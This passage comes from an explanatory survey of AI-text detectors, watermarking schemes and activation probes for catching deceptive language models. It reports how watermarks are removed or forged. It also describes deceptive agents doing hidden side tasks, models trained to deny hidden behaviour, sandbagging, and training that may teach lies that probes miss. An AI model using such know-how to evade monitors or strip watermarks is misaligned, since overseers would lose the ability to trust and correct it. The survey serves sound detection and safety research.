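At the default threshold, retraining raised the share of humanized essays caught from 73% to 97%, but it also raised the share of human essays flagged from 0.3% to 3.4%. Much of the apparent gain came from the classifier flagging more essays of both kinds. With both versions set to a false positive rate of 5%, retraining raised the catch rate from 95.7% to 98.3%. Adding output from the two lower tiers of humanizers raised the catch rate at the default threshold to 98.9% and the false positive rate to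 6%.

They also attacked the retrained classifier by training GPT-4o to rewrite text like the humanized essays that had got past it. The classifier still caught 93.2% of the new model's output at the default threshold, and all of it when the threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate. This is a harder test than a fixed set of humanized essays, but the attacker learned from only one batch of past successes and never used the classifier's scores to keep improving. The same people also built both the classifier and the attack, and outside teams broke many of the image detectors that had survived their own designers' attacks.

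Detectors that rely on predictability have a more basic problem with recent models. Wang and colleagues took 38 passages from US government publications of 2026 and had two current models rewrite them in a stereotypical AI style. At telling the originals from the rewrites, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT, a related detector, had 0.39. Both did worse than guessing because they usually scored the human originals as more machine-like than the rewrites. Wang and colleagues could not explain why. Their test covered only rewrites of human text, not text the models wrote freely. They cite another benchmark in which the same two detectors caught over 90% of text that a model had generated directly, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

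On a larger set of 92 government passages, a general-purpose model called Jev did better. Asked only who had produced each text, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the AI-styled rewrites and 0.86 after an open-source humanizer had reworked them. But at its natural threshold of 0.5, it also classified 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

### False accusations

A mistaken flag does more harm here than in a spam filter, because it can lead to an accusation of cheating. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

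The essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity. People writing in a second language may stick to common words and familiar constructions, which are predictable for the same reason that machine text is. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now contributed to the text.

Those detectors are old, and the problem isn't inevitable. Schnell also cites a study that built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers, probably because the human training essays came from the same kind of people, doing the same task, as the essays used to test the detectors. A teacher who uses a general detector usually can't be sure that its training data matches the students' writing in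 this way.

Comparing native and non-native writers also mixes up the effect of language with those of topic, purpose and other factors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) avoids this by comparing the same text before and after professional editing, across 135,389 pairs of academic documents and 13 detectors. Editing lowered the AI scores from some detectors and raised them from others, and the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13. Improving one's English may therefore raise or lower the risk of being flagged, depending on which detector the university uses.

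Karr and colleagues found large differences between fields in how often detectors flagged abstracts. Among unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology, while GPTZero flagged 1% and 15%. Some of the writers may have used AI, so these flags are not necessarily false positives. Across all the abstracts, including the rewritten ones, scores tended to rise with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, which suggests that detectors may be more likely to flag formal writing.

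Detectors can also flag AI help that an institution allows. When Gemini rewrote human-written abstracts without seeing the articles, Pangram flagged 64% of the results for the older papers and 80% for the newer ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt asked for better and more human-like prose, which goes further than correcting grammar. An institution that bans all AI rewriting would want these texts flagged, but one that allows help with language would be accusing people who had followed its policy, while missing nearly everyone who used the humanizer.

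The way detectors report their results makes such mistakes worse. Schnell points out that a result like "98% AI-generated" may be a raw model score or the share of sentences that look machine-written, rather than the probability that the student cheated. That probability also depends on how common cheating is.

### Writers who change their style

Innocent writers, like adversaries, have a reason to lower their detector scores, and the same methods may work for both. Liang's experiment shows that this incentive can be perverse, since a student who had written every word unaided could have reduced the risk of an accusation by having ChatGPT improve the vocabulary.

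The Notre Dame figures are consistent with this. Karr and colleagues humanized the original abstracts too, and for papers from 2023 to 2025 this reduced the share flagged by Pangram from 14.9% to 3.3% and by GPTZero from 8.9% to 1.5%. After humanizing, Pangram flagged originals and machine versions at nearly the same rate, about 3%.

It is much less clear how many people change how they write. Some may avoid words with a reputation for being AI favourites, or stop using a formal register that comes naturally to them. There is a hint of this in research abstracts. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reports an analysis in which the word "delve" appeared in 2.75% of abstracts in 2024 and 0.12% in the part of 2026 analysed. But the decline could also come from newer models using the word less or humanizers removing it.

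### Is the human baseline moving?

Fırat Mıhcı, the computational linguist whose analysis TechRadar reported, makes the broader claim that future detectors will learn from disguised AI text as if people had written it. In his account, one AI model drafts a text, another removes the telltale style, and an editor accepts the result, which enters the record as human writing. As Mıhcı puts it, "the disguise becomes part of the answer key". He founded HumanizeMy.ai, a humanizer service, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that detection is becoming hopeless.

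The evidence is a count of words in 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. The rise in mathematics, from 0.9 to 1.3, could be chance. The timing makes AI the obvious cause of the two larger increases.

The rest of the claim doesn't follow from these counts. They can't distinguish abstracts written by a machine from those that an author openly polished with AI or wrote using words picked up from reading machine text. As TechRadar describes it, Mıhcı's analysis also included no detector tests, so it can't show that the machine text went undetected or that detectors have become less accurate. The rise and fall of "delve" does suggest that any detector relying on particular words would go out of date quickly.

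In the Notre Dame study, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%. These results are compatible with human style having drifted towards AI style, which would make some of the newer flags false, but the flags may also be correct because the authors used AI. Training may explain part of the difference too, since companies use published text from before 2022 as examples of human writing, and the older abstracts may have been among them.

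Whichever explanation is right, detector companies face a dilemma over training data. Text from before 2022 is almost certainly human, and Masrour and colleagues used only such text as the starting point for their training. This keeps disguised machine text out of the human examples, so the feedback loop that Mıhcı describes is avoidable. But the classifier then learns how people wrote before chatbots, and it may flag people whose style has changed since. Newer text would be more representative, but some of it would be mislabeled. Researchers could measure fairly directly how much human writing has changed by having people write under supervision today and comparing how often detectors flag that writing with how often they flag similar writing from before 2022.

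## Watermarks with a public method and a secret key

The detectors of AI-written text covered so far look for traces that a model leaves by accident, which can fade as models change or people rewrite the output. A watermark is a pattern that the developer deliberately adds to the text. The detector only has to check for that pattern, using the same secret key that guided the model's choice of words. Such a key fits Kerckhoffs's principle much better than a classifier's parameters do.

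The pattern consists of ordinary word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey". Normally, a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine it instead, so anyone with the key can later check whether a text's word choices match the key.

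### Counting green words

In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model picks each token, a pseudo-random function uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction *γ* of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. As *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains, the model then adds a fixed amount *δ* to the raw score of every green token and samples as usual. If the green tokens had a combined probability of *p* before, they now have

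*pe*^*δ* / (*pe*^*δ* + 1 − *p*).

With *δ* = 2, a combined probability of 50% for the green tokens rises to 88%. But if the model gives a red word a 99.9% probability, the green tokens' combined probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore hardly ever forces a wrong word into a factual statement, but it also leaves almost no evidence of itself where the next word is nearly certain.

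The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text the share should be close to *γ*, because the lists are random and the writer knew nothing about them. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is how much the count typically varies by chance. An unmarked text of 200 tokens with *γ* = 0.5 should have about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If a text of that length has 140, *z* = 40/7.07, or about 5.7, which would occur in fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts.

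A short text with the same share of green tokens gives much weaker evidence. With 35 green tokens out of 50, *z* is only 2.8. Editing also weakens the evidence. If someone edits the 200-token text until half its tokens are no more likely to be green than by chance, the expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to 120, and *z* falls to 2.8.

The calculation gives a false positive rate without any sample of human writing. At a threshold of *z* = 4, the detector should flag about one unmarked text in 30,000. This assumes that the tokens are independent, so the calculation needs some correction for a text that repeats the same phrases. A plain or formal style doesn't make a false alarm more likely, which removes the main cause of false accusations against people writing in a second language. But these people may also use AI more often to translate or polish their own work, and that output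 carries a genuine watermark. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) report in *Watermarks Without Verification* that OpenAI raised this concern in 2024 when it explained why it hadn't released the text watermark it had built.

### SynthID-Text

Boosting green tokens slightly changes what the model writes. SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this on average. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, describes how it works:

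1. The system draws 2^*m* candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, where *m* is the number of secret keys. The same token can come up several times.
2. For each key, a hash of the key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate gives the candidate a value of 0 or 1.
3. The candidates meet in pairs in a knockout tournament with one round per key. A 1 beats a 0, and chance decides ties. The winner becomes the next token.

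Suppose the model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey". If a key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins whenever at least one of the two candidates is "overcast", which happens 75% of the time. Other keys favour "grey" by the same margin, and some favour neither. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance of being chosen.

To check a text, the detector averages the hash values of its tokens. The average should be 0.5 for unmarked text and, in this example, 0.625 for marked text. Further rounds add more evidence. If the model has only one acceptable word, both candidates are that word, and the average stays at 0.5.

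The paper's live test used about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, according to Nature Asia. Google served watermarked text to some users and compared how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It found no significant difference for the version that preserves the model's probabilities. Another version accepts slightly worse text in return for a stronger mark. According to Anthropic, human raters comparing answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. These tests show that Google could add the watermark without annoying users, but they involved no adversary. Google also ran the live test itself and published only aggregate results.

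Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version on two open-weight models. The watermark made no more difference to prose than changing the random seed did. It reduced the correctness of computer code by three points on one model and by too little to measure on the other. The detector did hardly better than guessing on code, which often has to be exact and so has few choices that the key can determine.

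### Recognising and forging a mark without the key

Someone who knows the algorithm but not the key can't rebuild the lists or hash values, so a single marked text should look ordinary to them. Publishing the method therefore doesn't necessarily help anyone recognise or forge a mark. An adversary who can collect enough output from the marked model can still do both to some extent.

Desyatirikov tested from outside whether Claude carries a watermark. The test asked the model to fill a gap in a sentence with one of four fruits, chosen at random, and checked whether the fruit it chose most often changed with the number just before the gap. A published version of the test detected no watermark in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In a redesigned version, the share of answers naming the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the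 number, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were not watermarked at the time.

Desyatirikov still recorded the result as inconclusive, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more than others. By November, Anthropic also listed the two comparison models as marked. One of them, Sonnet 5, now varied by 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's and with no refusals. The other, Haiku 4.5, still showed almost nothing. An open model with no watermark varied by up to 59 points on the same kind of test, so a large effect alone doesn't prove a watermark, but the change in Sonnet 5 makes one the most likely explanation. Even so, thousands of queries showed only that the model was probably marked, which Anthropic had already announced, and didn't make it possible to check an essay.

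Forgery means putting the mark on text that the model did not write, for example to make a developer look responsible for a defamatory article. Earlier researchers did this by collecting a large body of marked output and estimating which words the key makes more likely. Changing the list of favoured words, called the green list, more often can make this harder. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) contrasts Kirchenbauer's original design, whose lists depend on the preceding tokens, with a simpler one that uses a single list throughout. The single list is easier to work out but survives editing better, because changing one word doesn't alter the list for the next. A designer may therefore have to give up some protection against forgery to gain protection against removal.

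An adversary learns much more from a detector that reports detailed scores. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured this on four watermarks, two of them versions of Kirchenbauer's, with the detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the range of success rates across the four.

| What the adversary could see | Removal by rewriting | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rewriting | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
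|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70–95% | 2–34% | 0–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 81–99% | 2–40% | 0.3–1.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| A score for each token | 99.5–100% | 16–99% | 6–79% | 1–56% |

A yes-or-no verdict made the watermark a little easier to remove, mainly because the adversary could tell when to stop, and only slightly easier to forge. Token scores made both much easier. A single precise probability for the whole text reveals nearly as much, since an adversary can estimate a token's score by removing the token and checking how much the probability changes.

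Most watermarking schemes use the same key to mark text and to check it, so publishing a complete detector means publishing the key. Digital signatures avoid this by using different keys for signing and verifying, but according to Milis and colleagues, existing ways of putting a signature into text are either fragile or impractical. They propose using two keys, each of which guides the choice of about half the tokens. The developer publishes one key and keeps the other secret. An adversary who uses the public detector changes only the public half of the signal, and the resulting imbalance reveals the tampering. In the strongest of the forgery attacks they designed themselves, almost all the forged texts passed the watermark test, but checking for the imbalance caught most of them.

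### Why no watermark is impossible to remove

Secrecy of the key gives much less protection against removal, because an adversary can disturb a pattern without being able to see it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously harming the quality of the output. They proved that no strong watermark can exist under two assumptions:

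- The attacker can judge whether a text is still a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from one good response to practically any other.

The proof relies on the detector's low false positive rate, which means that it can flag only a small share of all the good responses to a prompt. After enough changes that preserve quality, the attacker's text is close to a random pick from all the good responses, so it is unlikely to carry the mark. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme, so keeping the algorithm secret would not help.

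Zhang and colleagues also removed three text watermarks, including Kirchenbauer's, with only minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

The assumptions don't hold equally well for every text. An attacker who can't follow a technical argument can't tell whether a change has broken it. The attack in the theorem can also take a good deal of work, and a watermark can still catch people who paste a chatbot's answer unchanged. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely but a complete rewrite will, and that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That last point makes sense if a person rewrites every sentence, but less so if another model does it.

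Having another model rewrite the text takes little effort, and the first row of the table shows that rewriting usually worked even without a detector to guide it. The loss of quality often matters more than the effort, since humanizers can change names and figures.

In October 2026 OpenAI introduced a watermark called textGrain, which by the company's own figures weakens quickly under moderate editing. Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily article, that at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and 80% of 200-token ones. In an editing test, it caught 92% of 400-token texts before any changes, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%. This test was static, because nobody used the detector to choose the synonyms.

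### Which models carry a watermark

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The watermarks apply worldwide, including to customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Text from six of the older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes certain generation settings.

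OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and says OpenAI will introduce it in phases. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that the marks cover eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the European Union, and that business customers elsewhere who connect their own software to OpenAI's models can choose to switch them on. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. The French developer Mistral published its own method on 2 December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports catching 91% to 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

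Each company's detector recognises only watermarks made with its own key, so a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Claude also marks its translations and edits of human work, which means the model may not have written all of a text that tests positive.

The scheme largely doesn't work for open-weight models. The watermark comes from the program that picks each token rather than the model's parameters, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Researchers have trained models to reproduce a watermark from their parameters alone, but anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, which may remove the watermark. Unmarked models also make it easier to remove watermarks from other companies' text, because someone can use one to rewrite a Claude essay without adding the new watermark that a marked model would leave.

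### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, notes that a later regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December.

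The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code by Kalina Bontcheva, Anja Bechmann and others, has about 190 signatory organisations. They must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens and offer a free way to check for the mark. If the general public may see the content, the public must normally be able to use the checking tool, so adversaries can query it too.

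Text is an exception because its watermarks are less reliable. Until better methods become standard, signatories may restrict the tool to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions. Anthropic and OpenAI do this. The stated reason is that weak results could mislead the public, but the restriction also makes it harder for adversaries to tell whether they have removed the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues mention a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark that gained over 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

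California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in early August 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. As passed in 2024, it requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free checking tool, but only for images, video and audio. So neither law currently requires a company to let the public query a text watermark detector.

The restriction on text may not keep adversaries out for long. The code entitles categories of institution to unlimited free checks, and an adversary needs access through only one of them. How much the adversary would gain depends on what the tool reports. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found the company's mark, which gave an adversary little help in tests by Milis and colleagues. But the code also allows tools to show how much of a text is AI-generated and which parts. Those details would help a teacher or an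 editor, but they are closer to the token scores that made forgery possible.

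## Probes that read a model's internal activity

The detectors covered so far examine what an adversary sends or publishes. A company that runs an AI model can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Researchers hope a probe can catch a model lying even when its text looks innocent, because a model that keeps up a consistent lie probably has to represent the truth somewhere in its activations.

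### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, the activation vector *h*. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*.

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by its own weight in *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*. If *h* is (2, −1, 0.5), *w* is (1.5, −0.5, 2) and *b* is −1, the score is 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 3.5. A word-counting spam filter does the same arithmetic with word counts. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the probe has only 4,097 parameters, so running it takes almost no compute compared with having a second model read the text.

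To train the probe, a developer runs the model on responses labelled honest or deceptive, records the activations, and uses logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the two groups. Setting the threshold requires only innocent data. If the developer scores 1,000 ordinary conversations and sets the threshold so that 10 of them exceed it, the false positive rate should be about 1% on similar conversations, but it could be quite different on other kinds.

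Many later studies build on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. In the training examples, the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and its reply is a simple factual statement supplied in advance. The same statement appears under both instructions, so the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the model's internal activity. Training excludes the last five tokens of each statement, which often determine whether it is true. The probe scores a new response by averaging its scores for the individual tokens.

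Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on situations such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, and reported AUROCs above 0.96. The true positive rate at a strict threshold is less certain. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the reported 96% rate on a set of role-playing examples only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. At an actual 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which uses no threshold.

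### One probe for every kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%.

They then tried probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses. With the original instructions, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen using separate examples, reached 0.721. Other probes each targeted one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. Using the best of these for each collection raised the average to 0.797.

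That last figure makes the targeted probes look better than they are, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing the results. But luck doesn't explain the whole result. When they picked a winner using half of a collection, the same probe came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. They also generated test examples of 16 known kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one on 12 of them.

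The original probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.374, on questions where the model's assigned role gave it a reason to deny a well-known fact. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the spokesperson was supposed to lie. A probe targeting overt lies classified the answer correctly.

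Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception worries it most and choose a probe to match. This works only if the organisation guesses correctly. On nine of the ten collections, a probe trained on examples from that same collection reached at least 0.993, so the activations contained enough information to separate the responses, but that information was hard to find without examples of the deception in question.

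### What the probe has learned to recognise

A probe meant to detect honesty may instead learn to recognise something that usually accompanies it, such as following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in eight earlier probes. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses to factual questions. They counted a false answer as a lie if the model's ordinary assistant persona would have answered correctly.

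In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could do well just by detecting that the model was playing a character. In the second, both answers followed the same instruction to play the character. In a third, the correct answer broke a formatting rule. The model might be told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

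| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements under honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
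| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Scores far below 0.5 in the last column mean that the probes mostly treated the answer that followed the rule as the honest one. The only earlier probe to do well in that column scored 0.20 in the first test, where it usually ranked the false answers as more honest than the true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided the problem by including training examples in which obeying the instructions meant giving a wrong answer. Their probe's perfect score is unsurprising because they built the training data to remove this confusion, but the probe also did best with the characters.

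The researchers expect other confusions to remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the formatting test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character instructions.

### Probes compared with other monitors

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to overcome these problems with more varied data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half contain a statement that the model should know is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript. About three quarters come from older datasets, with an added follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?"

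The paper evaluates four types of probe. Two read the activations at a single token, one with a linear formula and the other with a small neural network. The other two, EFC and axial, combine activations from many tokens and six layers. The axial probe is a small network similar to a language model, with around 7 million parameters, so the strongest results here are not for linear probes.

They then tested the probes on agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. Each agent had an ordinary job, and in some runs it also had instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored both possible answers:

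contrast = score with the answer "No" − score with the answer "Yes".

If the agent has started on the side task, "No" is a lie and should score higher. The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

The agents ran on three large open models: Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each model caught more of the steps after the side task began than any of the alternatives. The alternatives were a Kimi K3 monitor reading the agent's actions, the agent's own model reading those actions, and the probability the agent gave to admitting what it had done. The gap was largest on Qwen3.5-397B, where the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of those steps than the Kimi K3 monitor.

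The AUROCs were much closer. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. On BashArena, the other set of tasks, they reached 0.980 and 0.976. A busy operator would care more about the gap at the strict threshold.

The comparison favours the probes in a few ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the test data itself, and the best type of probe varied between models. On BashArena the question was specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. The text monitors were not given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under), while the instruction to do the side task probably left traces in the agent's activations. This last advantage is reduced because steps before the side task began were counted as innocent, and a probe that only detected the instruction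 would have flagged those steps too. Monitors from commercial providers, including Claude Opus 5.5, also did worse than they might have because the providers blocked many of the requests.

The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. They worked much better on large models than on the smallest ones. Nobody had trained the agents against these probes, so the results show how well the probes transfer to a new task but not how well they would work on a model that had adapted to them.

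### The labelling problem

Every figure above depends on knowing which responses were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. The most worrying kind of deception is strategic, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Telling this apart from simpler behaviour requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

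Deception doesn't always involve reasoning about what others believe. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned just that whining opens the door. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A model that gives wrong answers whenever it sees a certain phrase may be more like the dog than the poker player, and a detector that works on one kind of deception may fail on the other.

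Role-play also makes it hard to tell when a model is lying. A widely used honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller scene describing the agent's rigid posture and hidden adrenaline. Its reassurance to the president would count as a lie under the test, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

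A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. A researcher who labelled its answers about its identity as lies might be wrong, because Gemini may have believed them.

Suppose 40 of 100 responses labelled deceptive are really fiction. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag only the other 60, so its measured true positive rate would be 60%. A worse detector that reacts to fiction might flag all 40 fictional responses and only 30 of the 60 deceptive ones. Its measured rate would be 70%, although it misses half of the real deception.

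One response, used by Hollinsworth and colleagues, is to look for statements the model believes are false, regardless of its intentions. This makes examples easier to collect, but somebody still has to establish what the model believes. Another response is to use cases in which the model writes out its plan to deceive, but those can't show whether a detector would catch a model that didn't write its plan out.

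Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute point out that testing lie detectors is partly circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method has detected.

Researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. Some acted on a belief that the user was a woman while claiming not to know the user's gender. The models discussed the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning, which is good evidence that the denials were lies. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) of 0.85 when a prompt made models lie, but 0.52 on the trained liars, barely better than guessing.

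The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still ranked conversations with some accuracy, but a threshold set on everyday requests was wrong for these conversations. A threshold based on innocent data limits false alarms only if that data resembles the data the detector will be used on.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their axial probe on seven of these model types and one of their own. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths. The model's own probability of admitting the behaviour worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 to the probe's 0.908.

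Their own model shows how hard the labels can be to interpret. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. Either the probe missed nearly all the lies to free users, or the model did not "believe" it had the goal when talking to them and those denials weren't lies.

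### Failing on new kinds of lie

A model can also learn to detect lies from transcripts, without a probe. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's research blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings designed to make models lie. They usually established a model's belief by asking a neutral question, then checked whether the model contradicted itself under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with fuller information, about 25% changed.

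Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to judge whether a response was a lie, training on half of the kinds of lie and holding out the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the familiar kinds, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones, barely better than asking a model without this training. Learning to spot false denials of one ability helped with false denials of another, but learning to spot factual lies did not help with role-play. The researchers think the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting.

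They suggest three reasons. A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, so it may give a false explanation without knowing it is false. Some of the supposed lies may be reflexes. And a role may change what the model believes, in which case the "lie" label is wrong. They also found that combining more kinds of lie in training did not help, which seems to conflict with the steady gains from the FIBS dataset. But each of their training sets had only about 5,000 examples, and they trained language models to judge transcripts, so the result may not carry over to probes.

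These detectors failed to generalise to new kinds of lies, but the lies were not designed to evade them. The remedy for such a failure is to collect examples of the new lies and retrain the detector. If an adversary is trying to evade the detector, retraining may only lead them to find another way around it, as happened with spam.

A low score alone doesn't show which of these has happened. In Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If *t* is the true bit and *a* is the answer the game calls for, then *a* = *t* with allies and *a* = 1 − *t* with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't tell the two apart. With rivals they are opposites, so

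AUROC for *t* + AUROC for *a* = 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this game until it lied to the rival every time. The probe trained on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. That looks as if the model had learned to hide the truth, but a second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, ranked every test case correctly using the same activations. The first probe had lacked the examples it needed. (The prompt stated the secret bit, so the second probe may simply have read a stored copy of it.)

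### Training as the adversary

Training can put adversarial pressure on a probe even if the model has no information about the probe. If a developer uses the probe's output to decide which responses to reward, training will favour responses that the probe doesn't flag. The developer hopes these will be honest, but they can include lies that the probe misses, and Goodhart's law gives reason to expect some.

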